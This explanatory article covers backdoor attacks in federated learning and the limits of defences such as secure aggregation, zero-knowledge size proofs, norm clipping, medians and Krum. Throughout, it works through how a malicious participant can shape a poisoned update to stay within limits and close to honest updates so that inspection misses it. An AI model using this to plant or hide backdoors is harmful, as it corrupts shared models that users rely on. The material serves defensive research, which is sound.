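# Detecting backdoors planted through training updates, and why inspecting the updates can miss them

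## How a backdoor enters a model that many parties train

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A phone maker, for instance, can use it to improve a shared keyboard model without collecting what people type. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model's numbers. Whoever combines these changes never sees the data behind them, so a dishonest owner can teach its copy a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the owner chooses. Combining the changes carries this behaviour, called a backdoor or, in some papers, a trojan, into the model everyone uses. One defence is to inspect the changes before combining them. What the inspection must look for depends on how the changes are combined.

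### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. Many participants (also called clients) train a shared model through one coordinator (also called the server or aggregator). In each round, the coordinator picks a random sample of participants and sends them the model's current parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Each participant trains the model on its own data for one or more passes, then sends back an update, which is the difference between its final parameters and the ones it received. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model's parameters, and starts the next round with a new random sample.

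Averaging separately trained networks works poorly unless they start from the same parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result performed badly. When the two models shared a starting point, their average did better on the full training set than either model alone. Federated training gives every participant in a round the same starting parameters.

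In symbols, aggregation by averaging is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $w_t$ stands for the shared parameters in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update of participant $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that participant holds and $n$ for the total over the round's sample. Many backdoor studies replace the weight $n_k/n$ with an equal share for everyone. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, give the reason: a malicious participant could exaggerate the size of its data set to gain influence.

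In a simple example, ten participants update a single parameter, whose value is 0.50, in one round of training. Nine are honest and submit +0.03, −0.01, +0.02, +0.04, −0.02, +0.01, 0.00, +0.03 and −0.01, which average 0.01. The tenth is malicious and submits +0.11. If all ten updates have equal weight, their average is 0.02 and the parameter moves to 0.52. Without the malicious update it would have moved to 0.51, so an update 0.10 above the honest average shifted the parameter by 0.01. If the updates are instead weighted by data, and each honest participant has 100 images while the malicious one claims 900, the malicious update gets half the total weight and the parameter moves to 0.56.

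A real model repeats this arithmetic for every parameter it has, often millions of them.

### Cars that the model labels as birds

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a participant who wants the model to label cars with racing stripes as birds. The model sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images, into ten classes. The racing stripe is the trigger, the feature that sets off the backdoor. Some real cars have racing stripes, so the model can mislabel a photograph that nobody has altered. In other experiments, the trigger is a small patch of pixels that the attacker pastes into an image, or a phrase in a text.

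Two percentages describe the outcome of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the model labels 90 of 100 striped cars as "bird", the rate is 90%. In *SoK*, a review of attacks by several cooperating participants, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) count only triggered images whose true class is not already the attacker's target. This restriction matters for a pixel patch because a tester can paste it onto any image, including one of a bird. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images are birds, so a faultless model with no backdoor would have a 10% attack success rate if birds were counted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report exactly this rate for a pixel-patch attack that failed.

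Testing a model on ordinary images usually does not reveal a backdoor, because almost none of them contain the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 21 cars with racing stripes in CIFAR-10. If the trigger were that rare, a test set of 10,000 images would contain three or four examples, and a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.04 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy normally varies by more than that between training rounds. If the trigger is a pixel patch the attacker invented, the test set contains no examples of it. The network also has spare capacity, so it can learn the backdoor without doing its main task noticeably worse. Accuracy does sometimes fall. Dao and colleagues saw the clean accuracy of a sentiment classifier drop by more than 3% when an attack began, although accuracy over the whole attack was largely unaffected.

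The attack success rate would reveal the backdoor immediately, but a coordinator can't measure it without the trigger, which they don't have. Researchers have the trigger because they planted the backdoor themselves.

### Backdoors and attacks on accuracy

An attacker who just wanted to ruin the model for everyone could submit random numbers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies this as availability poisoning, and backdoors as integrity violations. Availability attacks degrade the model on all inputs, and an operator who watches the usual performance figures will normally notice them. In federated learning, they also tend to need a large percentage of the participants. A backdoor changes the output only when the trigger is present. NIST distinguishes both from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a small number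 of particular inputs.

Choosing a detector requires knowing which of these attacks it was designed to catch. Much of the early work on rogue participants grew out of research on Byzantine faults, in which a machine may send anything, and it produced robust aggregation rules that limit how far an outlying update can pull the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that this work assumed an attacker who wants training to fail, and so used random or negated parameters in its experiments. A backdoor attacker needs the shared model to keep working, because a drop in performance might prompt an investigation, so the malicious update has to serve the main task about as well as an honest one does. Most of what a detector measures in that update can therefore come from real training on correctly labelled data, with the backdoor as a small addition.

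### Eight participants in 80,000

Earlier work on backdoors mostly poisoned the training data. For example, an attacker adds images of striped cars labeled "bird", and the model learns to make that mistake through ordinary training. Federated averaging makes this method less effective because averaging shrinks one participant's contribution, and honest updates in later rounds weaken what remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that a participant also runs the training on its own machine, so it can alter the result before submitting it and make the update large enough to survive the averaging. They called this model poisoning.

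The paper's best-known comparison used next-word prediction on Reddit posts. Each of about 80,000 users counted as one participant, and the coordinator sampled 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a certain sentence with a chosen word. According to the introduction, a model-poisoning attacker needed to control 8 participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy (the paper's term for the attack success rate), while an attacker who could only poison data needed 400. The results section gives 0.01% and 2.5% of participants for a similar effect, which works out to 8 and 2,000. By either count, data poisoning required at least 50 times as many participants. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where model poisoning with 1% of participants matched data poisoning with 20%.

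The experiments ran for 100 rounds with 100 participants in each, which makes 10,000 updates. With eight attackers among 80,000 participants, an inspector would have to find about one malicious update in those 10,000. In a separate experiment, a single malicious update raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task, and the backdoor then weakened gradually as honest training continued. According to NIST, most such backdoors fade unless the malicious participants keep taking part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors with a trigger close to other participants' data, such as green cars, faded faster than those with rarer triggers. They also found that a backdoor planted when the model had nearly finished learning lasted longer than one planted early.

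These experiments were all simulations, using a word-prediction model with 10 million parameters and an image model with 2.7 million. The coordinator did not inspect the updates during them.

### Why honest updates differ

Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that inspection would have helped. One reason was secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. Another was that honest updates differ greatly because they are computed from different data, which is a problem even for a coordinator who sees every update separately. Each phone holds one person's photographs and messages, and some people produce far more of them than others. McMahan and colleagues regarded such heterogeneous data (called non-IID in most papers) as a defining feature of federated training, and learning from it is much of the reason for training this way.

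Some test datasets are already divided by person. Dao and colleagues use handwriting split by writer and Reddit posts split by author. CIFAR-10 has no such division, so experimenters deliberately divide it unevenly. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw a random mix of classes for each participant from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of proportions that add up to one. A parameter, α, controls how uneven the mixes are. All participants get the same mix as α grows without limit, and each gets images of only one class as α approaches zero. They gave 100 participants 500 images each and found that plain averaging performed worse as the mixes diverged. With five participants per round, accuracy fell to around 35%, compared with 86% for training on the pooled data.

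Backdoor papers use different values of α. Dao and colleagues list studies at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. The same value can also describe quite different data, because the formulas differ. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, whereas the 2026 paper assigns the full α to each class. With ten classes, its 0.5 is equivalent to 5 in Hsu and colleagues' formula. If all participants had identical, balanced data, two images drawn at random from one participant's mix would share a class 10% of the time. At α = 0.5, the average chance is 25% under the 2026 paper's formula and 70% under that of Hsu and colleagues. Comparing detection results from two papers therefore requires knowing each paper's formula as well as its α.

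Honest participants sometimes submit very inaccurate models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues took an image model that had already reached 91% accuracy and trained it for another 100 rounds. Of the 100 participants, 28 submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once, which is no better than random guessing among ten classes. None of them did so every time. A coordinator who rejected every update this inaccurate would have discarded much honest work, and the researchers expected the shared model to suffer as a result. This is a strong argument against judging updates by their accuracy, though some other measurement might still distinguish honest updates from malicious ones. The researchers tried several and reported that an adaptive attacker, one who knows the detector and shapes its updates to evade it, could get past them.

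### Counting what a detector catches

The percentages quoted for detectors have different denominators. Suppose a coordinator receives 1,000 updates, 50 of them malicious, and runs a detector that flags the suspicious ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest updates | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All updates | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of malicious updates that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of honest updates that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The acceptance rate is the share of malicious updates that the defence lets into aggregation. If the coordinator discards every flagged update and keeps the rest, this is 10 of 50, or 20%, so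 the acceptance and detection rates add up to 100%. They can add up to less if the defence also drops updates it didn't flag, for instance because it admits only a few per round.

Dao and colleagues compute precision and recall over rounds that include a malicious participant, and the false alarm rate over rounds that do not. Their precision figure therefore leaves out every false alarm from rounds without a malicious participant, which may be most rounds in a real deployment.

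Precision also depends on how rare attacks are. In the Reddit experiment, about one update in 10,000 was malicious. If the detector in the table still flagged 80% of malicious updates and 10% of honest ones, it would flag about 1,000 honest updates in every 10,000, and its precision would fall from 30% to less than 0.1%.

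## What the inspector can see

A detection rate for individual updates applies only if someone can examine each update separately, which is impossible in some deployments. Anyone choosing a detector, or judging a claim that someone inspected the updates, first needs to know what the inspector could see.

A coordinator that receives every update in the clear can measure each one, compare it with the others from the same round, keep a history for each participant, and add the update to a copy of the model to see how the copy behaves. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the coordinator has this access. Some coordinators also hold root data, a small clean data set that gives them a reference no participant supplied. For example, *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the coordinator could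 itself train on public data to estimate how large an honest update should be. Root data is useful only if it resembles the participants' data, which is harder to arrange when their data sets differ from one another.

Other inspectors see much less. In a network without a coordinator, participants exchange updates directly, and each sees only what its neighbours send. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator receives only the sum of the updates.

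### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation exists because updates can reveal the data behind them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Common networks for this task have at least one parameter per vocabulary word that changes only if the user typed that word, so the changed parameters reveal words the user typed. Training needs only the sum of the updates, so the coordinator doesn't need the individual ones.

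The participants first convert their updates to whole numbers between 0 and R − 1. All later arithmetic wraps around at R, as a clock wraps around at 12. For each parameter, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its own value and the other subtracts it. In the notation of the later version by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, participant $u$ sends

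$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

where $x_u$ is its real value and $s_{u,v}$ is the mask it shares with participant $v$.

Suppose R is 100 and three participants hold the values 5, 12 and 7, which add up to 24. The first and second agree on the mask 61, the first and third on 38, and the second and third on 90. The first participant sends 5 + 61 + 38 = 104, which wraps around to 4. The second sends 12 − 61 + 90 = 41. The third sends 7 − 38 − 90 = −121, which wraps around to 79. The coordinator adds 4, 41 and 79 to get 124, which wraps around to 24. The coordinator gets the correct sum, but each number it received was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. If the first participant had used a malicious value of 95 instead of 5, its masked value would have looked just as random.

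Phones often lose their connection partway through. If the third participant disappears before sending its value, its masks no longer cancel, and the coordinator gets 45 instead of 17. Each participant therefore splits its secrets into shares at the start and gives the others one share each. Enough shares reconstruct a secret, but a smaller number reveals nothing about it. The remaining participants can then help the coordinator remove the leftover masks. However, if an update is only late, it could arrive after the coordinator has reconstructed its masks, and the coordinator could then read it. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask. The others release shares of either a participant's pairwise masks or its private mask, but never both.

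Each pair of participants agrees on a short seed and expands it into a mask with as many pseudorandom numbers as the model has parameters, so they don't have to send each other full-length masks. With about 1,000 participants and a million parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later variant in which participants share masks with only a few others. For N participants, this reduces the amount of communication and verification the coordinator must do from the order of N² to N log N.

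The coordinator still knows who took part in each round, but it can no longer measure an update's size, compare two updates, or test one participant's model. The 2016 protocol is meant to protect participants from the coordinator, so it assumes that every participant follows the rules. *SAFELearning* (2021), which tries to make backdoors detectable under secure aggregation, notes that the masking lets an attacker submit any parameters.

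### One shifted value among a hundred

Suppose that honest updates to one parameter vary independently with standard deviation s, and that one of 100 participants adds 3s to its update. This shifts its own update by 3 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a sum of independent values grows with the square root of their number, so the sum of all 100 updates has a standard deviation of 10s, and the same shift is only 0.3 standard deviations of the sum. Averaging the updates doesn't make the shift easier to detect, because dividing by 100 shrinks the shift and the standard deviation equally.

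The table shows how often an inspector would notice the shift if the values are normally distributed and the inspector flags any value more than 2 standard deviations from the expected one.

| Updates in the sum | Shift, in standard deviations | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 5.5% |
| Any number, no attacker | 0 | 4.6% |

With a sum of 100, the inspector flags an attacked round barely more often than an honest one.

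The calculation also overstates what the inspector can detect, because it assumes that the inspector knows what value to expect. An inspector with 100 separate updates can compare each with the other 99 from that round, but an inspector with only the sum has to compare it with sums from earlier rounds, when the model was different. A real backdoor changes many parameters at once, and someone who knew the pattern of the change could combine the weak evidence from all of them, but that would require almost knowing the backdoor already.

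### Summing in small groups

A coordinator can recover some of this signal by running secure aggregation separately in small groups and comparing the group sums. *CQSA* (2026) proposes a clustered scheme of this kind, and lists as a drawback of ordinary secure aggregation that the coordinator cannot see Byzantine behaviour. In the example above, groups of ten raise the chance of a flag from 5.5% to 15%, and groups of four raise it to 31%.

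This gives participants less privacy. In a group of ten, each update is mixed with nine others instead of 99. If those nine all collude with the coordinator, they can subtract their own values and read the tenth. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites earlier work by So and colleagues showing that a coordinator can infer participants' data even from ordinary sums over many rounds, unless it chooses the participants for each round carefully.

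A suspicious group sum also doesn't reveal which member caused it. The coordinator must either discard the whole group, honest members included, or find another way to investigate them. A normal group sum is even less informative, because honest differences between participants can hide a small malicious change in a group of four as well as in a group of 100.

### Proofs about a hidden update

Another approach keeps each update hidden but requires its sender to prove something about it. In *RoFL*, each participant sends a cryptographic commitment to every value in its update. The commitment hides the value from the coordinator and prevents the participant from changing it afterwards. The participant also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the coordinator that a statement about the hidden values is true without revealing anything else about them. The coordinator can combine everyone's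 commitments to obtain the sum, so the proof applies to the same values that enter the model.

These systems prove that an update is within a size limit. The limit can apply to the change to each parameter separately or to the overall length of the update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Limiting the overall length requires an extra check because the arithmetic wraps around to 0 at R. With R = 100, a value of 10 has a square of 100, which becomes 0, so a large update could appear to have zero length. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that each value is small enough to prevent this.

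A participant who passes the check can change the sum by at most the limit. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (2022) states this bound for a related protocol, which has only a small, known probability of accepting a larger update.

Participants can also cheat by using masks other than the ones they agreed on, which corrupts the sum. RoFL detects the mismatch and abandons the round. Armadillo instead removes participants who break the protocol and finishes the round without them. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds a proof that the two members of each pair used the same mask, so the coordinator can identify an inconsistent participant.

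These proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer for large models. For an update of 262,000 parameters, Lycklama and colleagues measured about 155 seconds of computation on a powerful machine and about 500 seconds on a weaker one. Each participant uploaded 51 to 75 MB, which is 48 to 72 times the size of the unprotected update, and the coordinator spent about 20 seconds checking each participant's proofs. These requirements grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 2.7-million-parameter image model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used would require about 26 minutes of computation per participant per round on the powerful machine.

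Checking the per-parameter limit on only a random selection of parameters cut the time from 154 seconds to 9. The coordinator chooses the selection after the participants have committed to their values, so they can't tailor their updates to it. If 0.5% of an update's parameters exceed the limit, about 3,700 random checks have a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. The 0.5% is an assumption about the attacker, and an update that broke the limit in a single parameter would probably pass. The shortcut also doesn't work for a limit on overall length, because a single unchecked value can make the sum of squares wrap around.

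The newer Armadillo needs three rounds of communication per sum, compared with 9 to 13 for the closest earlier system that could also continue despite cheating. Ma and colleagues measured about 1.1 seconds of computation per participant for roughly 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for roughly 16,000. They designed Armadillo for small models and consider large language models out of scope.

An attacker can still choose any update within the size limit and give a valid proof for it. In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, an attacker who took part in every round gradually taught an image model to label one airline's planes as trucks, using only updates within the limit. The backdoor accuracy reached 50% after 500 rounds. In a digit classifier, a similar backdoor for sevens written in the European style took 75 rounds. Honest updates did little to correct the mistake, as with the rarer triggers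 that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested. For inputs common in the honest data, the attacker's success stayed below 10%.

Stronger proofs wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. An attacker who only poisons their data follows the training procedure exactly, so they could still give a valid proof that they performed every step correctly.

### Detectors that run on encrypted updates

In principle, a coordinator could run an ordinary detector without decrypting the updates. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from data that none of them can see in full. Lesaignoux and colleagues list several such systems. ShieldFL uses homomorphic encryption to compare the directions of updates, while BREA and ByzSecAgg use multi-party computation to select updates by their distances from one another. SEAR relies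 on trusted hardware instead.

Addition takes relatively little computation in these systems, but detectors need comparisons. A normal sorting program takes different steps depending on the values, so anyone watching those steps would learn something about the values. An encrypted version has to hide which steps it takes, often by doing as much work every time as the worst case requires. According to Lesaignoux and colleagues, this means that sorting and finding medians take a lot of computation, and even comparing two numbers takes a fair amount. Long updates add to the work. *Flamingo* (2023) rejects one common form of homomorphic encryption, in which several parties must cooperate to decrypt, because encrypting and decrypting large weight vectors would take a great deal of computation.

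If such a system works perfectly, it gives the same result that its detector would give on unencrypted updates, so it misses every backdoor that the detector would miss on those updates.

Lesaignoux and colleagues instead address whether the coordinator ran the filter it claims to have run. Their coordinator sees all updates in the clear, excludes those whose direction differs too much from the combined update, and publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it applied this rule correctly. Outsiders can check the proofs without seeing any updates. At the scale they studied, generating and checking the proofs took minutes, and accuracy under attack fell by less than 4% on average. The proofs help guard against a dishonest coordinator, but if a backdoored update is close enough in direction to the combined update, the rule requires the coordinator to include it, and the proofs will correctly show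 that the coordinator followed the rule.

A coordinator can also leave the updates encrypted and examine the combined model. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small clean data set to find neurons that are normally almost inactive, then rejects predictions during which these neurons become unusually active. It reports catching 100% of the triggered images in a model whose backdoor worked 99% of the time. This rate measures rejected predictions rather than detected malicious updates. The method doesn't identify who planted the backdoor or remove it from the model.

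### Assumptions about the attacker

How well a detector can work also depends on the attacker. Two detectors with the same detection rate may have been tested against very different attackers, so four assumptions about the attacker are worth writing down before choosing a detector.

- How many participants the attacker controls, and out of how many. Lycklama and colleagues consider fewer than 5% of the participants in a round realistic, though some of their experiments go higher. Ma and colleagues set their parameters for at most 5% and say that earlier work mostly tests up to 10%. Lesaignoux and colleagues allow up to half.
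- How the coordinator selects participants for each round. Lycklama and colleagues place their attacker either in a single round or in every round. In their digit experiment, 30 of 3,383 participants take part each time, so random selection would pick any given participant about once in 113 rounds. To have one malicious participant per round on average, an attacker would need to control about 113 of them.
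- Whether malicious participants collude. Lesaignoux and colleagues let them share information and coordinate their updates. Ma and colleagues also consider participants who collude with the coordinator, which threatens the privacy of the others.
- What the attacker knows. In RoFL, the attacker knows the size limit. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that it may know the task and the training procedure, but they keep the number of rejected updates out of the published proofs, since this feedback could help an attacker stay just above the threshold.

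### How many attackers a round contains

Controlling 10% of participants doesn't mean controlling 10% of every round. Suppose an attacker controls 10 of 100 participants, and the coordinator picks 10 at random each time. The first pick is honest with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99 if the first was honest, and so on. The chance that a round contains no attacker is

$$\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99}\times\cdots\times\frac{81}{91} \approx 0.33$$

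Rounds contain one malicious participant on average. A third of rounds have none, 41% have exactly one, 20% have two, and 6% have three or more. Rounds with at least one therefore have 1/0.67, or about 1.5, on average.

This variation limits a detector that always removes a fixed number of updates. Suppose it removes the most suspicious update in each round, and its ranking is perfect. In 100 rounds, it removes a malicious update about 67 times and an honest one about 33 times. Those rounds contain about 100 malicious updates, so it can detect at most about 67% of them. The same detector would score 100% in an experiment with exactly one attacker in every round.

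Random selection can also break a guarantee that depends on an honest majority. An attacker who controls 30 of the 100 participants will hold at least six of the ten places in about 4% of rounds.

The same arithmetic applies to sums over small groups. If all 100 participants take part, 10 of them are malicious, and the coordinator divides them at random into ten groups of ten, each group has a 33% chance of containing no attacker, so on average about 6.7 groups will contain at least one. Even if the coordinator could recognise every affected group, discarding those groups would remove about 57 honest updates along with the 10 malicious ones.

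## Checking the size and distance of updates

Several widely used defences need only the length of each update and its distance from the others. Each defence combines the updates from one round into a single update, which the coordinator uses in place of the plain average.

Five updates to a two-parameter model show how these rules work. Participants A to D are honest. E is malicious and has scaled up its update so that the backdoor survives averaging.

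| Participant | Update | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| B | (2, 4) | 4.5 |
| C | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| D | (6, 2) | 6.3 |
| E (malicious) | (16, −12) | 20 |

The honest updates average (3, 3), but the average of all five is (5.6, 0). *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that under any fixed weighted average, a single participant who knows the other updates can make the result take any value.

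### Norm clipping

The length of an update is also called its norm. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, point out that scaled-up updates are likely to be long, so a coordinator could simply ignore any update longer than some limit M. They assume that the attacker knows M and stays within it. Against such an attacker, ignoring long updates is equivalent to norm clipping, which shortens them to length M and keeps their direction:

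$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta\|/M)}$$

With M = 10, clipping halves E's update to (8, −6) and leaves the honest updates unchanged. The average becomes (4, 1.2). E still affects the result, but with five participants its clipped update can add at most 10/5 = 2 to the length of the average. Clipping doesn't label anyone as malicious, but a coordinator can also flag participants whose updates are longer than M before clipping.

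### Medians and trimmed means

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies two rules for training on machines that may crash or send arbitrary values. Both handle each parameter separately.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the submitted values for each parameter and takes the middle one. The five values for the first parameter are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 16, so the median is 3. For the second parameter, the values are −12, 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the median is 2. The result is (3, 2), an update that no participant submitted.

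The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. For m participants and a trimmed share β at each end, the result for parameter k is

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m}\sum_{x\in U_k} x$$

where $U_k$ contains the values that remain. With β = 0.2, the rule drops one value from each end and returns (3.67, 2.33). E could have submitted 16,000 instead of 16 without changing either result. The trimming also removes honest values, here A's 1 and C's 5. If β is smaller than the share of malicious participants, some of their extreme values can stay in.

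The geometric median works with whole updates. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\min_z \sum_k \alpha_k\,\|z - w_k\|$$

Here $w_k$ is what participant k submits and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. With equal weights, the geometric median of the five updates is (3.24, 2.83). No formula gives this point directly. *FedSECA* (2024) describes the usual method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, which starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the updates. Each update's weight in that average is inversely proportional to its distance from the current guess, so distant updates have little effect on the average.

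*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses this method because every step is a weighted average, which secure aggregation can compute without revealing individual updates. The method takes about three times as much communication as plain averaging. It assumes that participants follow the aggregation procedure honestly, even if the updates they submit are corrupted.

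### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues named their rule Krum after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. It returns the one update that is closest to its neighbours. The coordinator first assumes that at most f of the n updates are malicious, where 2f + 2 must be less than n. It then gives each update $V_i$ a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

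$$s(i) = \sum_{i\to j}\|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

The arrow means that $V_j$ is one of those neighbours. With five updates and f = 1, each update has two such neighbours. B's nearest neighbours are C, at a squared distance of 2, and A, at 10, so B scores 12. C scores 20, A 30, D 38 and E 690. Krum returns B's update, (2, 4), and discards the rest.

Restricting the score to near neighbours matters when attackers collude. If the score included every distance, one very distant malicious update could shift the centre of the whole group towards another malicious update, which would then have the lowest score.

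Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so it uses more of the honest updates than Krum does. With m = 4, it removes only E and returns exactly (3, 3). With m = 3, it also removes D and returns (2, 3.33). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) write in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, although nobody had proved it robust before their paper.

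The original Krum formula leaves out the f + 1 most distant updates, while the version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) leaves out f. Using that version here would give each update three neighbours instead of two, but it would not change the ranking of the five updates.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (5.6, 0) | 3.97 |
| Norm clipping, M = 10 | (4, 1.2) | 2.06 |
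| Krum | (2, 4) | 1.41 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 2) | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | (3.67, 2.33) | 0.94 |
| Geometric median | (3.24, 2.83) | 0.29 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | (3, 3) | 0 |

The ranking of the rules depends on the numbers chosen, but every rule does better than plain averaging because E scaled up its update, which moved it far from everyone else's.

If E had submitted (3, 4) instead, its squared distance to each of B and C would be 1, giving it a score of 2, the lowest of the five. Krum would return the malicious update and discard all the honest ones. This hardly matters with two parameters, because (3, 4) is almost the same as the honest average. But an update with a million parameters can be as close to the honest ones as they are to each other and still contain a backdoor.

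### A hidden change among a million parameters

If a model has a million parameters and each honest update consists of independent random noise with standard deviation s in every parameter, the squared length of an update is about 1,000,000s², so its length is about 1,000s. The random variations mostly cancel out, so the length varies by only about 0.7s from one honest participant to another.

A malicious participant adds a change of length 30s in one direction, on top of the same kind of noise. The change is almost at right angles to the noise, so the lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem:

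$$\sqrt{1000^2 + 30^2}\,s \approx 1000.45\,s$$

The update is longer by 0.45s, which is less than the normal variation. An inspector who flags any length more than 2 standard deviations from the expected length would flag this update about 9% of the time, compared with 4.6% for an honest update.

The coordinator then averages the update with nine honest ones, which shrinks the change to 3s and the noise in that direction from s to about 0.3s. The model therefore moves about ten times as far in the attacker's direction as noise alone would typically move it.

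Distances between updates are no more revealing than their lengths. Two honest updates are about 1,414s apart, give or take about 1s, and the hidden change puts the malicious update only 0.3s farther from an honest one. Krum is therefore only slightly less likely to select the malicious update than an honest one, and if it selects the malicious one, the model receives the full hidden change of 30s. A version of Multi-Krum that drops one update in ten would remove the malicious one less than a quarter of the time.

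The geometric median has the same difficulty. All ten updates are almost equally far from the centre, so it weights them almost equally and the result is close to the plain average.

The effect on the coordinate-wise median depends on how the change is distributed. If all 30s is in a single parameter, the value is extreme and has little effect on the median. If it is spread evenly, each parameter changes by only 0.03s. If all ten participants added 0.03s, the median would rise by exactly that amount, and because the change is so small, each participant would account for about a tenth of the rise on average. One malicious participant therefore moves the median by about 0.003s per parameter, or 3s over the whole model, the same as under plain averaging. The trimmed mean behaves in the same way.

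### Why the inspector can't look in the right direction

An honest update is typically within 2s of zero when measured only along the direction of the malicious change, while the malicious update is near 30s. But without the trigger, the inspector can't choose this direction in advance. Along a random direction, the change typically measures about 0.03s.

It is hard to detect a backdoor from the updates themselves. Each update, including the malicious one, is about 1,000*s* long and nearly at right angles to all the others. The backdoor makes up only 30*s* of the malicious update's length. Even if an inspector knew which updates were malicious, and all of them contained the same change, the inspector would have to average about 1,100 of them to reduce the noise to the length of that change. A round of ten updates, with perhaps one malicious, is far too little data.

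### What the guarantees cover

Several of these rules come with mathematical guarantees, which can sound as if they exclude backdoors. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires that

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|$$

where d is the number of parameters, σ is the noise in each of them, g is the update that honest participants would submit if there were no noise, and η is a factor that depends on n and f. For ten updates with one malicious, η is about 4.8. In the million-parameter example, the noise-free update would have to be longer than 4,800s, almost five times the length of the noise. As the model nears the end of training, g shrinks and this condition becomes harder to meet. That is also when Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors lasted longer.

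When the condition holds, Krum's result points on average in roughly the same direction as g, so training makes progress. The result can still contain a change that matters only when a trigger is present, because Krum was designed only to stop faulty or malicious machines from derailing training. The proof even covers rounds in which Krum selects a malicious update, since it only requires that update to be close enough to the honest ones.

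Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness by how far the combined update F can end up from the honest average $\bar{x}$, relative to the spread of the honest updates:

$$\|F-\bar{x}\|^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|x_i-\bar{x}\|^2$$

A smaller κ is a stronger guarantee. With one malicious update out of ten, their result gives a κ of at most about 2.6 for a Multi-Krum that keeps nine. In the example, this guarantees that the combined update is within about 1,500s of the honest average. Pillutla and colleagues' bound puts the geometric median within about 2,250s of the centre of the honest distribution. The actual errors may be much smaller than these worst-case limits, but a backdoor that moves the model by 3s would have to be hundreds of times larger to violate either one.

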